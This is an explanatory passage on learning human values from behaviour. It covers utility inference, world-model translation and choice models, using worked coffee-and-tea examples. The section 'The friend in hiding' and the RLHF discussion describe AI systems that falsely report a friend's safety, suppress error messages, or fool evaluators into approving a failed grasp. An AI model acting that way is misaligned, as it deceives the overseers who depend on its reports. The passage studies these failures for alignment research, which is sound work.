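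This may be the right answer for drinks, because people do have weekly treats, but the rule would treat any sufficiently regular behaviour the same way. A description of someone's brain effectively describes every choice they would make in any situation. The description is very long, but its length is fixed, and the number of possible choices can be far larger. Once the choices greatly outnumber the bits in the description, the rule selects the goal "do exactly what this brain would do". Every person then counts as perfectly rational, with the single aim of behaving as they do. An AI with that goal could only imitate the person, including their mistakes.

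The reply is to replace the assumption that all policies are equally likely with a simplicity prior, which Kosoy and Appel already recommend. A random policy whose shortest description takes n bits then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so regular behaviour is no longer unusual. The person's policy takes 4 bits, so its probability is 1/16, and the weight of the exact-choices goal falls from 8 to 2⁻⁷ × 16 = 0.125. If the policy had taken 10 bits, the goal would have taken 13, and the weight would still be 0.125. The goal's description is the policy's description plus 3 bits for "make exactly these choices", so the policy's length cancels and the weight is 2⁻³ in both cases.

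The weight of "likes coffee" is 2⁻³ divided by a share that can't be more than 1, so it is at least 0.125 whatever the details of the prior. If "always coffee" has a probability of 1/4 and the other 54 policies that do at least as well have about 1/50 between them, the share is about 0.33 and the weight is 0.38. Coffee is ahead again, by 3 to 1. But the weight is below 1, so g − K is negative and the person barely counts as an agent. That seems fair on this evidence, because a simple machine that always dispensed coffee would have done better at getting it.

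The same objection applies to Oesterheld's formula. If all ten cells are on, the goal "let exactly these cells be on" is both short and perfectly satisfied, so the formula may select it. The same repair works if the imagined chooser is more likely to pick a simple structure when several serve a goal equally well.

### What the reply costs

"Likes coffee" wins easily because it is only 3 bits long. Human values presumably take far more bits to describe. For a million-bit goal to beat "do exactly what this brain would do", the person must achieve it better than all but about one in 2^1,000,000 random policies, which are now sampled in a way that favours short programs.

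Short programs can be very good at achieving goals. For any goal U, a program can contain a description of U and search through all possible actions for the best ones. It needs only K(U) bits for the description plus a fixed number of bits, c, for the search, so its probability under the simplicity prior is roughly 2^−(K(U) + c). If it does at least as well as the person, g can't be much more than K(U) + c, so g − K(U) can't be much more than c, however skilfully the person pursues U.

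*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a newer measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). For a candidate utility function U and candidate starting beliefs, ADAM takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent by U, and subtracts the length of the description of U and the beliefs. The agent's score is the highest value for any choice of U and beliefs. A utility function that only rewards the agent's own policy scores about zero, as intended, but a reader pointed out that an explicit search program for a complicated goal gets a low score too. Kosoy agreed and said that the present version is only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count a program's running time as well as its length, so that a search through all possible actions would no longer count as simple.

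This is a sensible direction, but it means nobody can apply the repaired rule to a person yet. ADAM also raised a question about uniqueness. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions that give AIXI the same policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but conceded after comments from readers that this is false as stated. If a utility function is lowered only for what follows an action the policy never takes, the function changes but the policy is still optimal. Other versions of the conjecture may still be true.

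Soto suggests that a preference for short utility functions will tend to pick out people's real values and leave out their biases, because including the biases would make the description longer. But the preference can also favour a crude proxy for those values. Suppose that people care about a rich kind of happiness that excludes living as a brain in a vat. Compared with random behaviour, an ordinary person's behaviour is about as good at producing certain brain chemicals as it is at producing this happiness. The chemicals are easier to describe, so the rule ranks them higher as a goal. This second argument seems stronger, since the rule scores a goal only by how well the policy achieves it and how long its description is. Whether simplicity can separate values from biases at all is a question for methods that infer the two together.

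The boundary also affects the weights. Suppose a visitor made the tea on days 5 and 10, so the person made only eight choices, all of them coffee. If all policies are again equally likely, only 1 of the 256 possible policies does this well, and the weight of "likes coffee" is 2⁻³ × 256 = 32, fourteen times what it was. In Kosoy's scheme, the AI would have to notice that two programs were acting in the kitchen before it computed any weights.

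### Finding the user

A world contains many agents, but the AI is supposed to help only one agent or one group. PreDCA first looks for the AI's precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Soto's examples are the person who pressed the start button, that person's cat (which could have gnawed through the power cable), and distant aliens (who could have invaded long ago).

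Even this first step has a technical difficulty when a hypothesis already implies that the person creates the AI. Supposing that the person does something else then contradicts the hypothesis, so the framework can't determine what would follow. Kosoy suggests testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that don't specify whether the person creates the AI.

Kosoy proposes narrowing the list by keeping only agents whose g lies in the human range, which should exclude both cats and superintelligences, and perhaps by adding a rough model of human psychology. The AI can also look for the agent causally closest to it. In the 2023 version, the AI starts up in a room with the user, who reads everything it prints on a screen while it watches through a camera. The user and the AI affect each other quickly and in detail, and no other agent should interact with the AI as closely. The AI then infers a utility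 function from the policy the user had before the AI could influence it, a restriction that matters once the AI starts to act.

Kosoy warns that the threshold for agency must be set correctly and that the room must contain no other agents. Otherwise the result might resemble *The Fly*, in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing that a fly is in the chamber with him. In the coffee example, the visitor would have to leave before anyone switched the AI on.

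The classification also has to deal with possible simulators. The AI prefers simple hypotheses, and one fairly simple hypothesis might be that a powerful agent elsewhere is running it in a simulation. That agent could have prevented the AI from existing, so it would be a precursor, and the AI might end up serving it. Soto doubts that a model of human psychology would help much, because the space of possible simulators is vast and includes some very similar to humans. Kosoy hopes to prove that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar conclusions. The AI would then believe it was in a simulation only if the user had good reason to believe it too. This is still a conjecture, and it isn't clear that a human user is an agent of the required kind.

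### What nobody can compute

Oesterheld says that the formalisation is incomputable in theory and in practice. It adds up terms over all structures, time steps and utility functions, and the sum may be infinite or depend on the order of the terms. Using it in the real world would require translating it into our laws of physics and then supplying information about every particle. Oesterheld also worries that some trivial kind of structure with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check because nobody can compute the total.

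Kosoy's rule depends on K(U), and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A description of a goal proves that the goal's complexity is at most the description's length, but ruling out a shorter description would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, including those that run for ever. So a learner can only find upper bounds on K. With all policies equally likely, noticing the pattern in the teas raises the weight a learner gives the exact-choices goal from 0.125 to 8. A simplicity prior over policies removes this instability, but it also requires the complexity of every policy.

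K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long descriptions but could easily reverse a comparison between 3 bits and 7. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be reasonably stable for strongly agentic systems, and accepts that there is no canonical answer for a rock. Where humans fall between the two is unknown.

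The share of policies that do at least as well is no easier to calculate. Kosoy points out in reply to another reader that even a single policy's performance is uncomputable in ADAM, because it is an average over all the environments in Solomonoff's prior. Kosoy doesn't think these problems rule out the approach. The formulas specify what the AI should try to estimate, and a practical algorithm would make better and better guesses, much as existing learning algorithms approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning in simple environments without considering every hypothesis. No such algorithm exists for this specification, which Kosoy's 2023 overview still describes as informal.

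Both proposals also need goals that can be evaluated in terms of their own model worlds, and a person standing in front of two jars doesn't think in those terms. For Oesterheld, wanting coffee would have to be a function of the values of cells over all of history. For Kosoy and Appel, it would have to be a function of which programs the universe runs and what they output.

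## Deciding what the utility function is about

Suppose the learner has found the person in the kitchen and established that all ten drinks were the person's own choices. It still can't assign utilities until somebody decides what kind of thing has them. If the person likes the taste of coffee, utility depends on what the person observes. If the person wants the caffeine, utility depends on the state of their body. If the person enjoys tea as an occasional treat, utility depends on the whole history of drinks.

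The ten choices don't show which of these is right, but the answer affects what the learner should do. On day 11, the coffee jar might contain a decaffeinated brand that tastes the same. The learner can use it if the person likes the taste, but ordinary tea would be better if the person wants caffeine. If the person likes tea every fifth day, the learner should make tea on day 15 whatever is in the jar.

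### Observations, states and histories

A utility function over histories of the whole world can represent all of these preferences, because those histories include what the person tastes and what happens in their body. This generality makes the function harder to learn. If every day counts separately and in the same way, a utility function for coffee and tea consists of two numbers, one for each drink. A function over whole ten-day sequences consists of 1,024 numbers, one for each possible sequence, and the record contains only one of those sequences. The learner has to rely mostly on its prior to score the others.

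In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that a utility function over an agent's inputs never needs translating, because even if the agent's theory of the world changes completely, its camera still produces the same kind of images. AIXI avoids the translation problem by maximising observed rewards. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. Any signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

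### The friend in hiding

Dewey's observation-utility function scores the agent's own observations. A learner that infers its utility function from a person may instead learn to score that person's observations, which it can also manipulate. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the observations that follow the abandonment, since they include the same good news and a more comfortable life, though most people would not if they knew the truth.

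Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns a reward function from the comparisons. In their model, G(s) is the true utility of a sequence of states s. The person sees only observations, and B gives the probability that the person then assigns to each sequence. If each state always produces the same observation, a learner that ignores the difference between seeing and believing infers this utility function instead of G:

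G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | what the person observes in s) × G(s′)

The sum is over all the sequences s′ that might have happened. Say the operator values the friend's safety at 10, abandonment at −20 and the extra comfort at 3, and is 95 per cent confident in any report that the friend is safe. Hiding the friend then looks worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. Abandoning the friend looks worth 8.5 + 3 = 11.5, although its true value is −20 + 3 = −17. A learner that maximises G_obs will abandon the friend. (A warier operator might wonder where the money came from. If the extra comfort reduced the operator's confidence to below 85 per cent, hiding the friend would look better again.)

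Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best according to G_obs but not G with one that is best according to G but not G_obs. They prove that the first policy must make the person overestimate its performance by more than the second does (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real value to stop the person underestimating it (overjustification), or both. In one of their simulations, an AI that installs software learns to suppress error messages if the person reading the log thinks hidden failures are unlikely enough.

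A natural fix is to model what the person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what they believed could conclude that they wanted the ball grasped, and reward real grasping from then on. Similarly, it could attribute the operator's satisfaction to the friend's supposed safety rather than to the report.

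Even perfect knowledge of the person's beliefs may not be enough. If a is the utility of the friend's safety and b is the utility of the friend's abandonment, we can learn only the weighted average, 0.95a + 0.05b, from the operator's reaction to a report of safety. An average of 8.5 fits a = 10 and b = −20, but it also fits a = 8 and b = 18, which would mean that the operator wants the friend abandoned. The operator's reaction to a report of danger would help to distinguish these cases, but an AI that always reports safety never gives the operator such a report. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback, and can be large enough to make a terrible policy look best. In four small tests, a learner that modelled the person's beliefs found the best policy three times and an ordinary learner never did, though the researchers attribute one of the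 three successes to luck.

Defining utility on states also makes the learner depend on its own model of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward for a situation as an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. Errors in the model distort these probabilities, and therefore the reward function the learner infers.

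### Hibbard's two-stage proposal

Bill Hibbard suggested training a machine to recognise happy faces, and later proposed defining utility on a learned model of the world, with the people in that model assigning the utility values. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) starts from a circular problem. Learning human values accurately requires powerful AI, but powerful AI is safe only if it already has the right values. Hibbard therefore proposes that one system learn a model without acting, and that a separate agent use the model to act.

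The learning system takes a history h₀ and finds the single most probable program that could have produced it:

λ(h₀) = the program q that maximises P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−|q|)

P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h₀ in response to the actions in h₀, and |q| is the program's length in bits. An extra bit is worth including only if it makes the history at least four times as probable. A program that picks coffee with probability 0.8 every day gives the ten-day record a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 1 in 149. A program that picks tea every fifth day and coffee otherwise gives it a probability of 1, so it is chosen over the first if it is at most three bits longer.

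To learn what people value, the system needs a history in which people interact with an AI, but it isn't allowed to act. Hibbard therefore has many separate AI agents, which are safe and about as capable as humans, talk to people and act in its place. The system watches for a period set by its designers and then reports its model. Hibbard proves that it will report accurately and do nothing else. Its score depends only on the program it chooses and on a history that has already happened, so it can't raise the score by influencing anybody. The proof assumes that the other agents are safe, so a smaller version of the original problem remains unsolved.

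The acting agent uses the reported program, q₀, as its model of the world. The agent's history of actions and observations, h′, usually doesn't determine exactly what has happened in that world. Several histories z′ of the program's internal states may fit it, so the agent averages over them (Hibbard's equation 8):

u(h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q₀) × u₀(h′, z′)

The utilities therefore belong to what happened in the modelled world, and the agent's observations matter as evidence about it.

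To calculate u₀, the agent consults the modelled people. In the simplest version (equation 9), it asks the model of a person d, at the end of z′, to rate d's recent experience from 0 to 1. The program involves chance, so the answer can vary from run to run. If z″ is a run in which the person answers within a time limit and w(z″) is the rating, the result is the average

Σ P(z″ | z′) × w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

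Hibbard then replaces this with a version in which the rater is the person as modelled when the acting agent is created, so that the agent can't gain by changing people's tastes afterwards. Let z₀ be a possible state history of the world up to that moment. The person at the end of z₀ explores a simulation of the sights and sounds of the world at the end of z′, and then rates it. This gives equation 10:

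r(d, z₀, z′) = Σ P(z″ | z₀) × w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z₀)

The agent doesn't know exactly what the world was like when it was created either, so equation 11 averages over the possibilities:

r(d, z′) = Σ P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) × r(d, z₀, z′)

Finally, equation 12 combines the ratings of all N people on a list that the designers draw up when the agent is created:

u₀(h′, z′) = Σ f(r(d, z′)) / N

The function f rises more steeply for low ratings than for high ones, so the agent gains more by improving a bad life than by improving a good one by the same amount. For example, if f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, the average value of f is 0.58 for ratings of 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.625 for two ratings of 0.5.

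### What the ratings assume

This should help with the friend in hiding, because the modelled operator can look beyond the report. But the operator has only a short time to explore the simulated world and may not think to check on the friend. Suppose the operator would rate the world in which the friend is safe at 0.8, and would rate the world with the abandoned friend and the extra comfort at 0.1 after discovering the abandonment and 0.9 otherwise. If the modelled operator checks on the friend in a fraction p of the runs, abandonment gets an average rating of 0.9 − 0.8p, which is higher than 0.8 when p is less than 1/8.

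*The Pointers Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same kind of failure in an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a genocide is taking place in a country that few of the pictures show, people won't notice it and will rank that world too high, and the AI may then infer that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

Even with complete information, a rating may not measure what the person values. Hibbard concedes that the modelled person visualises a life instead of living it, and that human values don't meet the conditions for a utility function. The proposal also depends on how people use numbers, because Hibbard again relies on keeping everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 to compare them. Suppose one member of a household rates a kitchen with only coffee at 0.9 and a kitchen with only tea at 0.1, while another rates them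 at 0.45 and 0.55. With the same f as before, coffee gets 0.76 and tea 0.41. Favouring coffee is reasonable if the tea drinker hardly minds, but not if the tea drinker cares just as much and merely avoids extreme numbers.

Hibbard argues that every sane person would give human extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the agent would never cause it as a side effect. This conclusion seems too strong, because an agent that maximises an average could still risk extinction. If an action would permanently raise everyone's rating from 0.80 to 0.82 but had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, its expected utility would be slightly higher than that of doing nothing, with or without f.

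Probably no one could learn and run the model in practice, either. Hibbard proves that a computer can find the most probable program in finite time. A program that lists the observations always reproduces the history, and every longer program scores lower, so the search can stop at that length. But ten days of video at one megabit per second contain more than 800 billion bits, and each additional bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs. Because the system reports only one program, the agent also ignores any other program that is nearly as probable. The agent would also have to simulate people in enough detail to get their opinions of every future it considers. Soares notes that a very accurate simulation of a person might be sentient, which would raise ethical problems.

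*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) keeps the two-stage design and argues that future AI systems will learn models too complicated for people to understand. A self-driving car's model of the streets fits easily within its passengers' own understanding of the world, but an AI that learned about society by talking to billions of customers would have a model that doesn't fit within anyone's. Hibbard's agent can cope with this to some extent because it communicates with the modelled people through ordinary language, sights and sounds, so nobody has to work out which part of the program represents the operator's friend. A design that reads utilities directly off the model's states does require that identification, and it can fail even if the designers get the identification right at first.

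### When the world model changes

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states that an agent uses to model the world. Soares describes programmers who want a system to make diamonds. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds these atoms in the system's world model. Later, the system develops a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may find no carbon atoms in this model, so every outcome gets the same score. The system's actions then depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

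*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes a diamond-making agent that can only consider hypotheses about worlds made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the world it thinks contains the computer. In effect, the agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, which don't exist in our universe.

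De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis, and proposes a way to translate the old utility function into the new model. A mapping φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of the new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc uses the structure of the two models and ignores the names of the states. Let T₀ describe the effects of an action in the old model and T₁ its effects in the new one. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply T₀ and translate back, we should get roughly what T₁ predicts:

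φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

Here φ⁻¹ is a second mapping, from the old model to the new one, and need not be the exact inverse of φ. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both mappings to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers there are five. In the best of ten searches, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other position 0, which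 is what most people would expect.

This case is easy because the agent cares about only one position. If it had valued the four positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same mapping would give the five positions values of roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, making a step at either end worth twice as much as a step in the middle. Equal steps of 0.75 seem at least as natural, and the sizes of the gaps affect which risks the agent should take. The two models alone don't show which version the designers would have wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and isn't practical for large ones.

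Translating a utility function can also raise questions that the old function didn't answer. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who had never heard of neutrons would have no reason to decide whether diamonds made of it count. Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are persons, since we know a lot about their brains and abilities but still have to decide how much to care about them. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* suggests that the AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases. The AI would then have to infer the rule for translating values from people too.

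A learner that watches a person faces this problem from the beginning, because the person's model of the world already differs from its own. According to *The Pointers Problem*, human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Some of these may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but one that uses a better model will find no ghosts to make happy. The post describes this problem as the main conceptual barrier to alignment. It also acknowledges that a concept like "tree" corresponds to a real pattern that even an alien could recognise. The same is presumably true of coffee, but concepts like dignity, which people disagree about, are likely to be much harder.

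The learner may not need exactly the same concepts as the person. Lang and Forré represent a person's concepts as a list of features, each present to some degree. They prove that another list can represent the same values if a linear formula translates its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They make a preliminary proposal to use the internal features of large AI models for this purpose.

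### Outcomes that the record never touches

Even if the learner and the person understand the world the same way, a record of choices covers only a tiny part of what the person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference most of us have never had the chance to demonstrate. A system that only chooses songs can predict our tastes from those of similar listeners. A much more powerful system would also need to know what we think of things that have never happened to anyone, for which statistics about other people are least reliable.

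De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because we assume that the stranger values staying healthy and knows what scorpions do. More generally, people value many things because they help to bring about something else. A learner that knows a person's basic values and beliefs can therefore calculate the value V of an outcome o:

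V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

In this formula, r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake, and the sum is over the other outcomes x that o may affect. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. If having the flu is worth −10 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, then the vaccine is worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If she is already immune, it is worth nothing. If a new nasal spray comes out and she believes it would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, the learner can predict that the spray will be worth 1.8 to her. The learner couldn't predict this if it had only concluded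 that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, a mistake that de Font-Reaulx thinks might naturally arise in inverse reinforcement learning.

This seems right, but the learner needs r before it can use the formula. The person in the kitchen may value coffee for its own sake or because it makes them more alert. The ten choices are evidence only about coffee's total value to them, so they don't show whether decaffeinated coffee would be nearly as good or almost worthless.

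It is harder still when two basic values conflict for the first time. Suppose Miriam also values honesty for its own sake. She has always told the truth when she had nothing to lose by it, and has always got vaccinated when she could do so honestly. This year the vaccine is scarce, and she can get it only by lying about her age. If the lie has a value of −L, then lying to get the vaccine is worth 1.5 − L, so she will lie if L is 1 and refuse if L is 2. Her record shows only that she dislikes both the flu and lying, and more years of the same choices would add nothing. The instrumental structure of her values doesn't help either, because she doesn't value honesty and avoiding the flu as means to each other.

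An indirect comparison might help. If Miriam once refused to tell a similar lie for £50, and decided £40 was too much to pay for the vaccine, then she cares more about not telling the lie than about getting the vaccine, provided a pound was worth the same to her both times. So the difficult cases are pairs of values that no chain of past choices connects. In some cases, Miriam may not know which matters more, and there may be no settled answer for the learner to find.

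Lang and Forré's framework specifies exactly when numerical ratings would settle such a question. In their model, each feature has a weight, and a rating gives the weighted sum of the features that the person believes are present. If Miriam rates only situations in which she is both healthy and honest, or neither, her ratings give only the sum of the two weights. A total of 10 could mean 9 for health and 1 for honesty, or the reverse. The ambiguity disappears if scaling and adding the combinations of features she has rated can produce every combination that can occur in the world. Here, one rating of a situation in which she is healthy but dishonest would be enough. Choices reveal less than ratings, since she can choose health over illness and honesty over lying without showing how strong either preference is.

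De Font-Reaulx expects that a learner with the right kind of model could easily infer that people don't want large catastrophes. This is plausible because a catastrophe damages almost everything people value, so it hardly matters how much weight they give each thing. The weights matter a great deal for something like a drug that doubles people's lifespans but makes them less affectionate.

A person's choices may never reveal how much weight they give to some values. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of caring about the happiness of people one will never meet. Suppose a person's utility is their own comfort plus k times a stranger's happiness. If the person can't affect the stranger's happiness, that term cancels out of every comparison between options, and the person makes the same choices whether k is zero or enormous.

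Inferring values from other values also requires knowing what the person believes. Someone who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty by examining which models of the world an agent might have, given its behaviour, and what it might therefore do in a new environment. Even if the learner correctly infers what the person believes, those beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it has little effect on their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

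## Choosing a model of how values lead to choices

Even with the right candidate utility functions, expressed in the right terms, a learner still needs a choice model, a rule for how a utility function and a situation lead to choices. To apply Bayes' rule to the tea on day 5, it needs the probability that someone who prefers coffee would make tea. The strictest choice models set this probability to zero. Looser models allow for random slips or particular kinds of mistake. They fit more records, but each choice is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

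### Perfect consistency

The strictest model is the economic theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Under this theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was also cheaper, the shopper strictly prefers the first, because they could have bought the second and a little more. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved exactly which finite lists of purchases a utility function can explain.

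Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on coffee and tea. In week 1, coffee costs £1 a cup and tea costs £2, and the shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. In week 2, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £8. So the choice in week 1 implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the choice in week 2 implies the opposite. If the shopper had bought six cups of the cheaper drink and two of the more expensive one each week, the other week's basket would have cost £14, and the two choices would not conflict.

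Afriat's theorem covers any number of purchases. A utility function that increases with quantity fits the list if and only if we can give each basket i a number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ such that, for every pair of baskets i and j,

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j − cost of basket i, both at the prices when the shopper bought i)

Here uᵢ is the utility of basket i, and λᵢ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time. For the inconsistent shopper, the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. A computer can check such inequalities quickly, and the check doesn't require a particular formula for the utility function.

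The theorem requires utility to increase with quantity because otherwise a function that gives every basket the same number would fit every list. Similarly, a function that rates coffee and tea equally fits the ten-day record, since the drinks are free and the person takes one cup a day. If we rule out that tie, no function fits. Whether the choices are inconsistent also depends on what the utility function assigns values to. If coffee on day 1 and coffee on day 5 count as different things, the person never faces the same choice twice and can't contradict themselves.

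Afriat also proposed a way to measure how inconsistent a record is. We count a basket as strictly preferred only to those that cost less than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and look for the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the shopper above, e is 0.8, so the purchases are consistent with a shopper who wastes up to 20 per cent of the budget. The measure doesn't identify which purchase was the mistake.

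### A constraint from every decision

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, make the same assumption about decisions with uncertain outcomes. If a person chose action a when action b was available, then a must have had the higher expected utility:

Σ P(o | a) × U(o) > Σ P(o | b) × U(o)

The sums run over the possible outcomes o. If the learner knows the probabilities, each decision puts a linear constraint on the unknown numbers U(o). The remaining candidates are the functions that satisfy all the constraints.

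Suppose the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella assigns a utility of 1 to staying dry with both hands free, 0 to getting wet, and u to staying dry but carrying the umbrella. If the walker takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent, u is more than 0.4. If the walker leaves it at home when the chance is 30 per cent, u is less than 0.7.

To choose a value between 0.4 and 0.7, Chajewska and colleagues start with a probability distribution over utility functions and look for a function within the permitted range that has high probability. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2013) explains how to estimate such a distribution from a database of other people's partly known utility functions. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) describes a variant that needs no prior and picks the point farthest from all the constraints, which here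 is 0.55.

The calculation is harder when one decision leads to another. Suppose a person goes to a café that serves tea and juice instead of one that serves only water, and nobody has seen them choose between tea and juice. The first café is worth as much as the better of its two drinks, but a maximum isn't linear in the utilities. Chajewska and colleagues replace it with a linear upper bound, which here is the sum of the two utilities. If tea is worth 0.6 and juice 0.5, the bound is 1.1, while the café is actually worth 0.6. Using the bound never excludes the true utility function, but it allows many false ones. Hansen and colleagues instead fill in the missing choices with guesses based on the choices they have seen. In their experiments, this was more accurate and needed less data.

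All of this assumes that the walker never makes a mistake. Suppose that on a third day, when the chance of rain is 65 per cent, the walker leaves the umbrella at home. That requires u to be less than 0.35, but the first day requires it to be more than 0.4, so no utility function fits, however many consistent decisions we also observe. Hansen and colleagues point out that when someone does two different things in the same situation, a method of this kind allows only two explanations: the two actions are exactly tied, or the person's utilities have changed.

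Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, add a third explanation by treating inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms processes the whole record at once, while the other adapts as new choices arrive, which suits a person whose preferences change. They report that both approach the true function after very few observations, though researchers can check this only when they already know the true function.

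The learner still has to decide which choices were deviations. The value of u is between 0.4 and 0.7 if the walker forgot the umbrella on the third day, but below 0.35 if the walker took it by mistake on the first day. Dropping either choice makes the remaining choices consistent, so the learner needs to know how probable each mistake is.

### Boltzmann choice

A common way to supply that probability is Boltzmann choice, also called softmax:

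P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) / Σ exp(β × U(x))

The sum is over all available options x. The parameter β describes how rational the person is. If β is 0, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows, the person takes the best option more reliably. Mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces U.

The walker's three decisions no longer contradict each other. If u is 0.375, taking the umbrella on the first day and leaving it on the third were both mistakes, but each lowered expected utility by only 0.025. Even a walker with β = 10 would make a mistake that small about 44 per cent of the time.

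With only two options, the formula depends on the difference between their utilities. If d is the utility of coffee minus the utility of tea, then P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). Suppose β is 1, d can be +1, 0 or −1, and the learner initially assigns these three values equal probability. For each d, the probability of the ten-day record is P(coffee)⁸ × P(tea)².

| Coffee minus tea | P(coffee) on any day | Probability of the record | Posterior |
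|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.00590 | 0.856 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.142 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.000015 | 0.002 |

This matches what most people would infer from the record, but the answer depends on β. With β = 10 and the same three candidates, someone with d = +1 would make tea about once in 22,000 days, so two teas in ten days are nearly impossible. The learner then assigns a probability above 0.99999 to the drinks being tied, which is the same odd conclusion that came from assuming perfect consistency.

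If d can be any number, the record determines only the product βd. The best fit gives coffee a probability of 0.8, so βd = ln 4, or about 1.39. That could mean β = 1 and d = 1.39, or β = 10 and d = 0.139. Often this doesn't matter, because rescaling all of a person's utilities never changes a recommendation, but it does matter if β varies between situations. Suppose somebody picks drinks half asleep, with β = 0.5, but books holidays carefully, with β = 5. If they choose coffee over tea as often as they choose the sea over the mountains, the difference in utility is ten times as large for the drinks. A learner that assumes a single β will treat the two differences as equal, and may give up far too much on drinks for a better holiday.

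The sign of β matters even more. A person with β = −1 tends to choose whatever they like less. If the learner assumes β = −1, the first and last posteriors in the table swap, and it assigns 86 per cent probability to the person preferring tea. Nobody would assume that a person chooses this way all their life, but the observed choices alone can't rule it out. This is a simple case of a general impossibility result for learners that don't know a person's biases.

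*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives one justification for the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a person chooses the probabilities of their actions to maximise expected utility minus a penalty. If the penalty is the negative entropy of the probabilities, which is lowest when all the options are equally likely, then the best probabilities are exactly those given by the Boltzmann formula. So we can think of a Boltzmann chooser as someone who incurs a penalty for being precise.

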